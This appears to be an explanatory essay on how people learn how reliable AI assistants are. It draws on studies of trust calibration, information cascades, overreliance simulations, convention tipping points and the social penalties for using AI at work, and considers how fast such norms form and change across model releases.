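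*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* also found no sign that people's trust became better calibrated with experience, although the AI in this study wasn't trying to persuade anyone. In the study, 418 people in the UK each looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions, along with an AI's estimate of the risk of melanoma, a score for how reliable the estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They rated how far they trusted each prediction but never learned the true diagnosis. The evidence is weaker than you would expect from a study of this size, because the researchers couldn't get a reliable fit from the models meant to trace calibration from case to case. Still, it is hard to see what participants could have learned from, since few of them could judge a melanoma themselves.

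### Months of ordinary use

Regular users have far more experience than participants in an experiment, but much of it teaches them little. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German technical college three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also tried four increasingly difficult mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. Their success rate was 95% on the easiest problem and 48% on the hardest, where their confidence that the solution was right exceeded their actual success by about 35 percentage points.

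People stayed confident in their solutions to the harder problems but became less sure that they could prove them correct. This would be expected if people's use of AI grows faster than their ability to check its answers, because AI lets them attempt problems whose answers they can't judge. But the three rounds had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left along the way, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore can't show that using AI caused the gap, or that practice failed to narrow it.

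*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 187 German-speaking people who used language models. Of these, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One wrote that they hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule out being affected.

Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Someone who already expected mistakes has no reason to change her mind when she finds one, so unchanged trust isn't necessarily a failure to learn. Some of the losses happened during the survey itself. After seeing an example of a hallucination, one participant wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure, though they had counted those answers as good until then.

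That way of counting can mislead a user for as long as she uses it. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and she discovers three of the ten mistakes. If she counts all the other answers as right, she will conclude that it is 97% reliable. Another user might check only the ten answers that look most doubtful, find four wrong, and conclude from those ten alone that it is 60% reliable. More experience will make both users surer of their figures without bringing either of them closer to 90%.

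The learning rule works only if the checked answers are a fair sample of all the answers. Checking the doubtful ones is still the best way to catch mistakes today, but to learn how reliable the system is, a user also needs to check some answers that look fine, which is extra work with no obvious reward. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, so most people probably rarely do either kind of checking.

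### Which uses supply feedback

People learn most easily about tasks where they soon find out the truth without having to look for it. But Jones and colleagues point out that everyday feedback can come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come. The table applies these points to some common uses.

| What the user asks for | How she finds out | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
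| Code that she runs herself | An error message or a wrong result, often within minutes | Faults that appear only in unusual conditions |
| Directions, opening hours, a recipe or a simple repair | She tries it, usually the same day | A better option that she never tried |
| A new version of her own text | She reads it and knows what she meant | Small changes of meaning |
| A single fact | Only if she looks it up elsewhere | Most plausible errors |
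| A summary of something she hasn't read | Only if she reads the original | Anything left out |
| Advice on diet, money or a career | Months or years later, if at all | Whether other advice would have worked better |
| A historical, political or personal question | Often never | Possibly every mistake |

In these uses, feedback also reveals some kinds of error more readily than others. A user notices at once when a program crashes, but a program with a security hole may run for years without any visible problem. A traveller who finds a museum closed knows that the opening hours were wrong, but one who never hears about a better museum doesn't know that the answer left it out. Over time, people may become good at predicting visible errors and wrongly assume that hidden ones are just as rare.

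Medical questions show how slow learning from feedback can be. Someone who asks one health question a week and properly checks one answer in ten collects about five checked answers a year. Even if all of them are correct, she needs more than five years to rule out a 10% error rate. At the current pace of releases, the model will have changed dozens of times by then, so most of her checked answers will have come from models she no longer uses. To get a useful estimate while it still applies, she has to use answers that other people have checked.

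## Learning from other people when the truth keeps moving

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a user who checks ten answers will get an estimate of its accuracy that is typically off by nine or ten percentage points. A thousand such users have checked ten thousand answers between them, and pooling their results would cut the error to 0.3 points. If each user checks one answer a day, the group will have all ten thousand in ten days, well before the next release.

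This works only if users have evidence to share. Jones and colleagues found that when people never learned the correct answers, an assistant's record made no clear difference to how much they followed it. A thousand such people can share only their initial opinions, so averaging them gives a very precise measure of what people assumed. Averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes either. If everyone counts the errors they missed as right answers, the group's average estimate of the assistant's accuracy will be as inflated as the individual estimates.

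A large pool also holds a lot of old evidence. Suppose the ten thousand answers came from a release that was right 70% of the time, and the next release is right 90% of the time. After another thousand checked answers, the overall average is still only 72%. *Adaptive Social Learning* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020) simulated a similar problem with ten computer agents that shared their beliefs about the weather. At step 200 the evidence switched from sunny to rainy. The agent tracked in the paper began to change its forecast only around step 350, moved first to cloudy, and reached rainy around step 550. When the agents discounted their old beliefs a little at every step, so that new data counted for relatively more, they adapted almost at once but were never again fully certain. A group must therefore trade speed against steadiness, as a single user does when choosing a learning rate.

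### How copying wastes evidence

People rarely see the AI answers that others have checked. They see one colleague using the new release for client letters, or another who has gone back to writing her own. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites a 2018 finding that seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. But people learn much less from someone's choice than they would from the evidence behind it, and they may learn little more from a long run of choices than from the first few.

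Suppose the staff of an office decide, one after another, whether to use a new release for tax questions. Each has tried it privately, and a trial points to the right decision 70% of the time. They can see earlier decisions but not the results of earlier trials. Clara's trial goes well, so she adopts the release. Dan's goes well too, and he does the same. (If it had gone badly, his evidence would have cancelled out Clara's and he would have tossed a coin.) Eva's trial goes badly, but she reasons that Clara's went well and Dan's probably did, so she adopts the release against her own evidence. The fourth person learns nothing from Eva's decision, because she would have adopted the release whatever her trial showed. He is therefore in the same position as she was, and he and everyone after him adopt the release regardless of their own trials.

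This is a cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and their own evidence no longer reaches anyone else. Economists described this in 1992, and *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. In the office example, the group settles on the wrong decision about 25% of the time, only slightly less often than one person deciding alone (30%). Copying starts after two or three people on average, so an office of a thousand uses no more evidence than an office of ten. If all thousand people had posted their trial results on a noticeboard, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

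Everyone in the office acts sensibly. Eva is right to think that two good trials outweigh one bad one. But the people who come later lose out, because they could have used her result.

### Telling new opinions from old ones

People can do better if they share estimates as well as choices. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from neighbours about a changing state*, ask when a group that shares estimates can keep up with a changing truth. In their model the truth is a number, θ, that moves a little in every period:

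θ next period = ρ × θ now + a random change

The constant ρ sets how much of θ's current value carries over to the next period. In each period, a person gets imperfect evidence of her own about θ and sees her neighbours' estimates from the previous period. She combines them into a new estimate, which others see in the next period. Her neighbours' estimates partly repeat what their own neighbours thought earlier, so old information keeps circulating.

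Dasaratha and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a fully informed source, many media outlets, and a member of the public who learns only from the outlets. The outlets receive the source's news one period late and combine it with their own current evidence. Suppose a chatbot's reliability has just risen from 70% to 90%. If every outlet gives equal weight to the old figure and its own evidence, the outlets' errors cancel out and their reports average 80%. Reading more outlets would not help, because their reports would also average 80%.

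Now suppose half of the outlets have better evidence and give it a weight of 0.8, while the rest give theirs a weight of 0.4. The first half report 86% on average and the second half 78%. A reader who knows the weights has two equations:

0.8 × new + 0.2 × old = 86

0.4 × new + 0.6 × old = 78

Solving them gives a new reliability of 90%. In effect, she multiplies the first average by 1.5 and subtracts half of the second. The poorly informed outlets mostly report what people used to believe, so she gives them a negative weight to remove that from the total.

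Dasaratha and colleagues prove that the same method works in large networks with many links. Groups follow the truth about as well as anyone could if each person has many neighbours, the neighbours' evidence differs enough in quality, and everyone allows for the old information in what they hear. If everyone's evidence is equally good, the group does worse, sometimes much worse. For a large group of this kind where everyone sees everyone else and ρ is 0.9, their formulas give an average squared error 23% higher than it could be when the error variance of each person's evidence is twice the variance of one period's random change. When the error variance is twenty times that of the random change, the average squared error is two and a half times as high as it could be.

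Giving one person worse evidence can even help everybody, including her, because the others can then use her estimates to identify the old information. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (2019), an earlier draft of the paper, says that diversity is "in a sense, more important than precision". In the draft's calculations for real social networks of several hundred people with 10 to 20 neighbours each, varied evidence again led to much better learning.

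Evidence about AI probably varies in quality. A programmer who runs the code a chatbot writes has better evidence than someone who asks it about history, and many people know both kinds of user. But hardly anyone subtracts one group of friends' opinions from another's. Dasaratha and colleagues also study naive learners, who treat each neighbour's estimate as if it contained only fresh evidence. These learners do much worse, and no set of positive weights fixes the problem as long as everyone relies partly on other people.

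Users could get most of the benefit more simply if each report stated its date and the version it described. They could then ignore reports on earlier releases and wouldn't have to work out who was repeating outdated information. However, many people who recommend a chatbot don't know which version they used.

People can also help a group by relying on their own evidence slightly more than is best for them individually. If everyone did this, more fresh evidence would circulate and everyone would eventually gain, provided nobody gave negative weight to anyone else's opinion. Dasaratha and colleagues cite a 2010 review of experiments in which people did rely on their own evidence more than was best for them.

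### Someone has to keep checking

Fresh evidence usually takes time or money to collect, so people have a reason to let others collect it. *Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024) studies how much people can gain by copying others in this situation. In the paper's model, one of two actions is right at any time, and the right one switches with a small probability in each period. Each new person sees one or more of other people's earlier actions, decides whether to spend time or money on evidence about the present, and then acts. For AI, the two actions could be relying on a chatbot for some task and doing it by hand.

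Suppose a check is right 80% of the time and uses up 5% of the value of a right choice. If a right choice is worth 1, someone who always checks gains an average of 0.75 per choice. If copying gave more than that, everyone would copy, no new evidence would come in, and the copied choices would soon be out of date. If it gave less, everyone would check, and copying would become worthwhile again. Lévy and colleagues find that when each person sees one earlier choice, copying and checking end up giving exactly the same average, 0.75, unless the truth changes so often that everyone has to check. About 21% of people check when the truth has a 2% chance of changing in each period, 56% check when the chance is 5%, and everyone checks when it is above about 8%. At every rate of change, people average 0.75, the same as if they could not copy.

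Seeing two earlier choices doesn't help either, although it would if the truth never changed. Suppose everyone follows a rule that seems sensible, copying when the two choices agree and checking only when they conflict. Suppose also that just after the truth changes, only 1% of people make the right choice. Almost everyone then sees two wrong choices and copies them. The share who are right takes five periods to reach 10%, then climbs to 94% in the next eight. Lévy and colleagues call the slow phase inertia and the fast phase a snowball.

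The inertia also gets worse the longer things stay the same. In this example, the minority shrinks by 60% per period while the majority is right, but grows by at most 60% per period after a switch. Each period without a switch adds about two periods to the next delay. Eventually hardly anyone sees a conflict, and the group stays with one choice whatever happens. To prevent this, some people have to check even when everyone they can see agrees. If the same is true of AI, a long period without noticeable changes makes people slower to adjust when a release does change something.

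One person who disagrees can therefore be very informative. By the paper's estimates, someone who sees a single dissenter in an otherwise unanimous sample should think the dissenter is probably right. A colleague who suddenly stops using a popular chatbot may be tired of it, but she may also be the first to have checked it since its last update.

In other versions of the model, copying can help when people see three or more earlier choices and each person's own evidence is weak, because choices then vary enough to show that something has changed. Copying also works very well when evidence takes no effort to get and is occasionally overwhelming. Lévy and colleagues also show that a planner who could tell people what to do would need only a tiny share of them to check, and almost everyone else could safely copy. People deciding for themselves don't reach that result, because the person who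 checks bears the burden and most of the benefit goes to others.

Alan Rogers found a similar result in the study of cultural evolution in 1988, now known as Rogers' paradox. He simulated a population in a changing world and found that letting people copy each other, which takes less effort than learning alone, did not improve how well they were adapted to it. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) repeats the simulation with 1,000 people and a 1% chance that the world changes at each step. Someone who learns alone finds the right behaviour about 63% of the time, after a penalty for the effort of learning. Copying has no such penalty and always works if the person copied is right and the world has not just changed. People with the right behaviour survive more often, and newcomers inherit the survivors' way of learning.

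The first copiers do well because most people around them have learned for themselves. Copying then spreads, so fewer people learn anything new and the copied behaviour is more often out of date. Copying stops spreading when it does no better than learning alone. Collins and colleagues' measure of how well the population understands its world is 0.58 with or without copying.

They then add an AI that learns from everyone at once and gives people its knowledge for free. The result is still 0.58. Blocking the AI whenever people would do better alone makes them rely on it less, but doesn't change the result. The result rises to about 0.89 when people try the AI's answer first and work the problem out themselves if it fails, though the gain is smaller when the world changes fast.

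However, Collins and colleagues' formula for this strategy assumes that people can tell when the AI's answer has failed. A programmer often can, but someone with a question about her pension usually can't. In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI makes a person slightly worse at learning alone, and the population ends up understanding less than it would without this harm. People who stop checking may similarly lose the skill to notice a bad release.

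Collins and colleagues simulate people learning about the world from an AI. Rogers' original model is a better fit for a different case, in which people learn from each other how reliable an AI is. In that case, the AI's reliability is the changing world, and people copy each other's habits of using the AI.

### Seeing others accept answers

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates people learning about an AI from their own use and from each other. Each run has 400 people and 100 steps. At every step each person faces a task and has three options:

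- She can solve it alone, which takes effort on hard tasks.
- She can accept the AI's answer, which costs little but may be wrong.
- She can use the AI and verify its answer, which takes time but lets her catch some errors.

She usually picks the option she expects to turn out best, given what she believes about the AI. Then she updates that belief. If she verified the answer, she learns whether it was right, partly right or wrong. If she accepted it unchecked, her evidence is weaker and makes the AI look better than it is.

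Biswas measures overreliance by counting 1 for each wrong answer that someone accepts unchecked and 0.5 for each partly right one, then averaging over all tasks. Without social influence, the score ranges from 0.03 for a good AI on easy tasks to 0.28 for a weak AI on hard ones. Most of the social simulations use the weak AI and hard tasks.

When people learn from their neighbours' experiences, their beliefs move closer together but overreliance stays at 0.30 to 0.31. It makes little difference whether links are random or a few people have very many. To see why, suppose three people think a chatbot is right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and each moves halfway towards the group's average. Their beliefs become 60%, 70% and 80%, and the average is still 70%. If the chatbot is really right 90% of the time, they now agree more but are no closer to the truth on average, and the person who had it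 right has become less accurate.

Well-connected people can shift the average if they pass on opinions instead of experiences. When the best-connected people started out wary, overreliance fell from 0.30 to 0.27. When they started out trusting, everyone's trust rose slightly but behaviour hardly changed, because most people were already accepting too much.

Biswas then makes accepting an answer unchecked more attractive when more neighbours have just done the same. Overreliance rises to 0.51, and people verify the AI's answer on only 0.4% of tasks, down from 29%. They have stopped checking because they see that others don't, even though the AI hasn't become any worse. Checking declines gradually as this social influence gets stronger, so a real organisation might not notice.

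Biswas tests remedies with a somewhat weaker social pull. Regret in the table is how much worse people do than someone who always picks the best option given the AI's true reliability.

| What people see or pay | Tasks verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| They see others accept answers unchecked | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking also becomes much cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |
| The pull of others' unchecked use is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
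| They also see others verify, which has a strong pull | 100% | 0.07 |

In this simulation, seeing others verify answers eliminates overreliance, while making checking easier does little. But the comparison favours visible checking, because Biswas makes seeing others check more than three times as influential as seeing others use AI without checking. When that influence is weaker, people recover only partly from overreliance, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

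In Biswas's simulation, the AI's quality never changes during a run. Biswas lists this as a limitation, along with a fixed network and a simplified account of checking. The simulation shows how a group can come to rely too much on a system that stays the same, but it can't show how long the group would take to notice a new release.

When the 400 people verify 29% of answers, they check about 117 per step. At 0.4% they check fewer than two, and unchecked use gives only weak evidence that makes the AI look too good. This suggests that if a release made the AI worse after checking had fallen this low, the group would have little reliable evidence of the change. Biswas also limits how certain people can become, so their beliefs could still change if evidence arrived. Changing the AI's quality halfway through a run would show how long that takes.

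### One label for everyone

In the office example, at least the first few people had separate trials. When everyone consults the same AI, even early agreement may come from a single source. Lu and colleagues study labels that show social media users whether an AI has classified a news story as true. Each user forms an impression of the story, sees the label and earlier users' verdicts, and then gives her own verdict.

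The result depends on whether users think the AI is at least as accurate as their own impressions. If they do, the first user follows the AI's label, so her verdict reveals nothing about her own impression. The same is true of every user after her, so even a thousand endorsements of the story contain no more information than the AI's one prediction. If users think the AI is less accurate than they are, early users sometimes contradict it, and their verdicts can correct its mistakes before a cascade begins.

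Lu and colleagues simulate users whose own impressions are right 70% of the time, with an AI that is right only 55% of the time. When users think the AI is less accurate than they are, the group settles on the truth about 77% of the time. When they wrongly think it is more accurate, the group follows every label the AI gives and is right about 55% of the time, which is worse than having no AI.

Trusting a good AI too little does much less harm than trusting a weak one too much. By the formula in the paper, a group that underrates an AI with 90% accuracy is right about 86% of the time, four points less than if it followed every label. The group that overrated the weak AI lost 22 points. An AI can be more accurate than every user and still make the group less accurate if the group follows it outright. If the AI is right 75% of the time, so is a group that follows it, but a group that also keeps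 using its own impressions is right about 82% of the time. In this example, following the AI outright is better only if the AI is right more than about 85% of the time.

These figures suggest that when a release might have made a system worse, a group should be quicker to lower its trust than to raise it. But they are based on the assumption that ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice are equally harmful. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may lose much more by ignoring good AI advice than by occasionally accepting bad advice.

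Lu and colleagues compare the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which groups of 11 people judged news stories one after another. Participants' own impressions were right only about half the time and the AI was right 75% of the time, so a fully rational participant would have followed the AI at once, but most didn't. When people saw the AI's prediction after forming an impression, they gave it about half the weight of that impression on average, but more than three times the weight of another participant's verdict. About 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, which was enough to start a cascade. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its prediction ended up right well under half the time, compared with about 54% for groups that didn't see it.

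One remedy, tested in simulation, is to give different users predictions from different AIs. In a mixed group, this raised the share of correct outcomes from 77% to 88% with weak AIs, and from 85% to 99% with strong ones. But the simulation assumes that the AIs make mistakes independently. Chatbots trained on much of the same text probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Where the models fit real users

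Some of the assumptions in these models are realistic. People take account of what others choose, and many would rather let someone else do the checking. It is less clear whether they consider that their friends may all be repeating the same source. Dasaratha and colleagues cite experiments with conflicting results on this, depending on the task and the participants.

The models fit AI less well when they assume that everyone is learning about the same thing. Users of one chatbot may have different versions, and they use it for different tasks. A programmer's honest report that it is excellent may mislead a nurse. According to Biswas, even the finding that shared experience leaves overreliance unchanged can fail if people mostly know others whose tasks are unusually easy or hard.

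Lévy and colleagues also assume that people know how often the truth changes and how good everyone's evidence is. Chatbot users know neither, since companies don't announce every change. Users may check too little because they think nothing has changed, or keep checking long after it stops being worthwhile.

How people respond to information also depends on who it comes from. *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025) models students who discuss how good an AI assistant is. Allies' opinions move closer together, while opponents' opinions move further apart. If that is realistic, a correct report about a new release could push some people further from the truth because it came from an opponent. This model also leaves out changes in the AI's proficiency "as a first pass".

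Lu and colleagues' data don't fill that gap, because the AI's accuracy stayed the same throughout their experiment. Biswas proposes a field experiment that varies whether people see colleagues verifying AI answers or accepting them unchecked. If the researchers also replaced the model halfway through without telling participants, they could measure how much sooner the groups that saw colleagues verifying answers noticed the change.

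## How fast norms form and change

In Biswas's simulation, people who saw others verify an AI's answers began to verify the answers they got, although the AI had not changed. A norm like this can substitute for knowledge. A trainee in an office that checks every citation doesn't need to know whether the AI invents one citation in ten or one in a thousand. Following the rule protects her as long as whoever started it had good reasons. Norms can therefore let many people benefit from evidence that only a few have. But people may keep following a norm after the facts behind it have changed, so its value depends on how quickly they adopt it and drop it.

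Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people approve of). *Would I regret being different?* gives the example of an online meeting. If everyone's camera is on, a newcomer can see the descriptive norm, but she has to guess what the others would think if she turned hers off. With AI, the two kinds of norm can easily conflict. An office may require staff to verify AI answers, while a new employee sees everyone paste them in unread. Descriptive norms tend to influence people more, so she will probably do the same.

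### How quickly groups agree

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) watched conventions form among players of an online game who started with none. Two players saw the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it without consulting the other. They gained 50 cents each if the names matched and lost 25 cents each if they didn't, then moved on to new partners. Players didn't know how many others were taking part and were paid only for matching their current partner.

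When any player could meet any other, groups of 24 all settled on a single name by rounds 20 to 22, and a group of 96 took about as long. When players could meet only four fixed neighbours, they sometimes reached local agreement sooner, but different local names then kept each other from spreading. After 25 rounds, only about a third of the group, on average, used the most popular name.

People who learn about AI from a few close colleagues are more like the players with four neighbours. Each office may quickly settle on its own habits while other offices keep different ones. That suits nurses and programmers, who need different rules, but it can also keep a firm with a bad habit from coming across a better one. Every name in the game was as good as any other, so the experiment measured only how fast people agree, and an office could agree just as fast to accept every AI answer unchecked.

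### Overturning a convention

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used the same game to measure how many people it takes to change a convention. The researchers divided 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began using a different one and kept to it. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the other players adopted it. In one comparison, the attempt failed in one group and succeeded in another that had just one more confederate.

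The researchers explain this with a model in which players choose the name they expect to pay best, given their recent pairings. If a quarter of a player's partners use the new name and she remembers her last twelve pairings, there is about a 1.4% chance that the new name came up in most of them. If she remembers only four, the chance is about 5%. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a smaller minority can change the norm when memories are short. By the same reasoning, a few persistent colleagues should find it easier to change an office's habits if people discount what they learned from older AI releases.

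Centola and colleagues don't expect the 25% figure to hold everywhere. Real people get attached to their habits, and reformers sometimes give up. Group size matters too, since a quarter of a team of eight is two people, but a quarter of a profession may be tens of thousands.

### Staying with a norm that does harm

In those games, neither name was better than the other, but a new AI release can turn a sensible norm into a harmful one. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied norms that become harmful in this way, with 1,020 students in 54 groups, mostly of 20. In each round, randomly paired students each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one they began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have gained by switching. A student whose choice differed from her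 partner's paid a penalty, which was largest when most of the group disagreed with her, so the first to switch lost the most.

The tipping threshold is the share of the group that has to switch before an ordinary member gains by following:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of switching ÷ largest penalty)

If the benefit is 14% of the largest penalty, the threshold is 43%. If it is 40%, the threshold falls to 30%. The researchers predicted that groups would change only when the threshold was under about 35%, and their prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions below.

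| Version of the game | Threshold | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from switching | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Instant news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading a change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
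| A poll of the group's own preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

With only six groups in each version, a difference between three and four means little, but a difference between none and five is hard to explain by chance. The poll showed students that others also wanted to switch, without changing anyone's pay. When students instantly saw what others chose, they learned that nearly everyone was still choosing blue, and fewer of them tried to start a change. Students who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, apparently to avoid the losses of a transition.

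Suppose an office stopped using AI for summaries after some early mistakes, and a later release is good enough for the task. Everyone may privately know this and still wait for someone else to risk using it first. An anonymous staff poll might help more than a running count of who has switched. A habit of accepting answers unchecked could survive a bad release for the same reason.

People who enjoy going against the majority may help norms change. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* argues that they help a population keep up with a changing environment, because they have already left the common choice when it stops being the best one. They can also lead the way back if it becomes the best again. But those who lead a change often end up worse off. Most of the students who led a switch in Andreoni and colleagues' game would have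 earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

### From rounds to months

The games are much faster than office life. Andreoni and colleagues' sessions lasted less than 75 minutes, and *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials* (Centola, 2018) explains that the trials ran until each player had completed a minimum number of interactions. How many months the rounds represent depends on how often people see what a colleague does with AI. If they see it every working day, 22 rounds take about a month. If they see it once a week, the rounds take five months, long enough for a company that launches a model every five or six weeks to launch about four. If they see it once a month, the rounds take nearly two years.

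Even these figures could be far off. Players saw their partner's choice clearly and lost money at once if it differed from their own, while an office worker may never find out how a colleague wrote a report. But courts and employers can impose a rule without waiting for one to emerge, and a shock can change behaviour almost overnight. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshakes, which suddenly became inappropriate when the Covid-19 pandemic began. It also explains that the timing of change is usually hard to predict because people can share good reasons to change without acting on them together. The games are therefore more useful for understanding what keeps a norm in place than for predicting when it will change.

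### Wikipedia's early rules

Wikipedia has a much longer record of norms in real use. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) traced the links between 1,976 pages where editors of the English edition set out and discuss their norms. They measured each page's centrality by the chance that a reader following links at random would land on it.

Wikipedia's 20 most central norm pages in 2015 all existed by the end of 2006. Most were created before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% of the active editors it had at its 2007 peak. Pages' centrality in 2001 was also strongly correlated with their centrality in 2015 (0.87). Later editors added many essays and comments, but these rarely became as prominent as the early rules.

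Two of the lasting pages are "Citing sources", from 2002, and "Verifiability", from 2003. Both are about where a statement comes from, so they make as much sense when Wikipedia has few errors as when it has many. This may be one reason they lasted, but the study didn't compare general rules with specific ones, so it can't show this. Being early wasn't enough by itself, since many old pages never became important.

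A single failure can also lead to a lasting rule. Wikipedia's page on biographies of living people dates from 17 December 2005, 18 days after John Seigenthaler's article about a false Wikipedia biography of him. The timing suggests that the hoax prompted the page. Ten years later it was the fifth most central of Wikipedia's norm pages.

Wikipedia editors don't necessarily obey a rule because its page is central in the network, and the rule's meaning can change while the page stays central. Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest that editors who dislike an old rule may find it easier to reinterpret than to replace. This fits Steinsson's finding that articles became much tougher on fringe views under the same neutrality rule. If AI norms develop similarly, the few people who write a profession's first rules may shape its habits for many years, even though they write them when hardly anyone has much experience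 of AI. A rule such as "Check the AI's work" could also survive for decades while people's idea of a proper check changes completely.

### The price of standing out

Players who stood out in the games lost money, while people who stand out in an office may feel regret or lose their colleagues' respect. In *Would I regret being different?*, 245 people in the UK imagined that they were new at a consulting firm and had to write a market report. They had noticed that their manager or colleagues usually asked a senior analyst for help, or usually used an AI tool. The scenario then had them do one or the other, and the client disliked the report.

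On a five-point scale, going against the norm added about 0.25 points of regret and using AI added 0.89. People who had used AI reported average regret of 4.3 when the norm was to ask an analyst and 3.9 when the norm was to use AI. Whether they had watched a manager or colleagues made no significant difference. This study built on an earlier one by Bogard and Shu, which found that breaking the norm mattered more than using AI, so the relative size of the two effects is uncertain. Participants also only imagined the regret. Still, the result suggests that people keep to an outdated custom partly because they expect to regret a failure less if they did what everyone else does.

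They also have reason to worry about what others will think. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do. In a hiring task from the same researchers' *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), evaluators who didn't use AI themselves were less willing to hire people who did.

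This disapproval may have little to do with whether the AI is right. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), people counted small pictures in five grids, and some of them could look up an AI's answers, which were always correct. Another 491 people could then give up some of their own money to destroy part of the counters' bonuses. They destroyed 36% of the bonus for counters who had used the AI on all five grids, compared with about 10% for those who had no access to it. Every counter they judged had a perfect score, so they seem to have been punishing a lack of effort. A norm like this could persist no matter how reliable AI becomes.

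It can also make people rely on AI too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when this stayed private, but in 26.2% when they knew their evaluator would see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. Their fear of being penalised was realistic. When Almog later asked some of the freelancers to evaluate each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

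Some evidence suggests that the penalty for using AI at work fades as more people use it. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers rated the author of identical code as 9% less competent if they believed the author had used AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study took place at a Chinese technology company where 41% of engineers had adopted AI, and that the penalty came from those who hadn't. The 2026 paper ran a similar test with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code, and found no detectable penalty, though the engineers did rate code lower when its author had a junior title.

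The two companies differ in many ways, and some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the note about AI, so this isn't proof that a norm changed. People probably also accept AI use more easily in programming than in many other tasks. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports much less criticism of AI use for code and schedules than for personal and social tasks. Schilke and Reimann, whose thirteen experiments Butler and colleagues summarise, expect the penalty to persist even as AI spreads.

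### What hidden use conceals

Many people hide their AI use when they expect a penalty for it. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that freelancers have an especially strong motive, because their next job depends on clients' ratings. Denying AI use may not help much, though. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, people who reported that they hadn't used the AI lost 11.5% of their bonus, slightly more than the 9.7% lost by people whose non-use was on record.

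When people hide their AI use, it looks rarer than it is. Suppose 60% of an office uses AI but half of those people hide it. A colleague who would start using AI if she saw 40% of the office using it sees only 30%, so she waits. *Modelling social norms* describes a similar problem called pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that few others share their private view. This can help norms survive after most people have privately turned against them, as may have happened with the teachers who banned Wikipedia but used it in their offices.

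When people hide their use of AI, they also hide how they check its work. If an accountant secretly drafts reports with AI and carefully checks every figure, her trainees can't see her checking and copy it.

The cases that do come to light are also a biased sample. Suppose AI drafts 100 letters for an office and five contain serious mistakes. The mistakes reveal that AI wrote those five, but people admit to using it for only ten of the 95 good letters. Their colleagues then know of 15 AI letters, a third of them bad, and will be slow to notice a release that makes the AI better. In an office that loves AI, people may instead keep quiet about its failures, and their colleagues will then be slow to notice a release that makes it worse. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes a lecturer who wouldn't share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who "won't hear anything bad against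 it".

### Which rules outlast a release

Some norms, such as "don't let a chatbot count things in a picture", address a particular weakness. This was good advice when Niszczota and Grützner prepared their experiment, because many models still struggled to count. The researchers could therefore use only grids that Google's Gemini had counted correctly. Other norms, such as "check every citation" or "whoever signs the report is responsible for it", set out a procedure that applies whatever the weakness is. The norm for Wikipedia, "start there, but do not cite it", was of this second kind.

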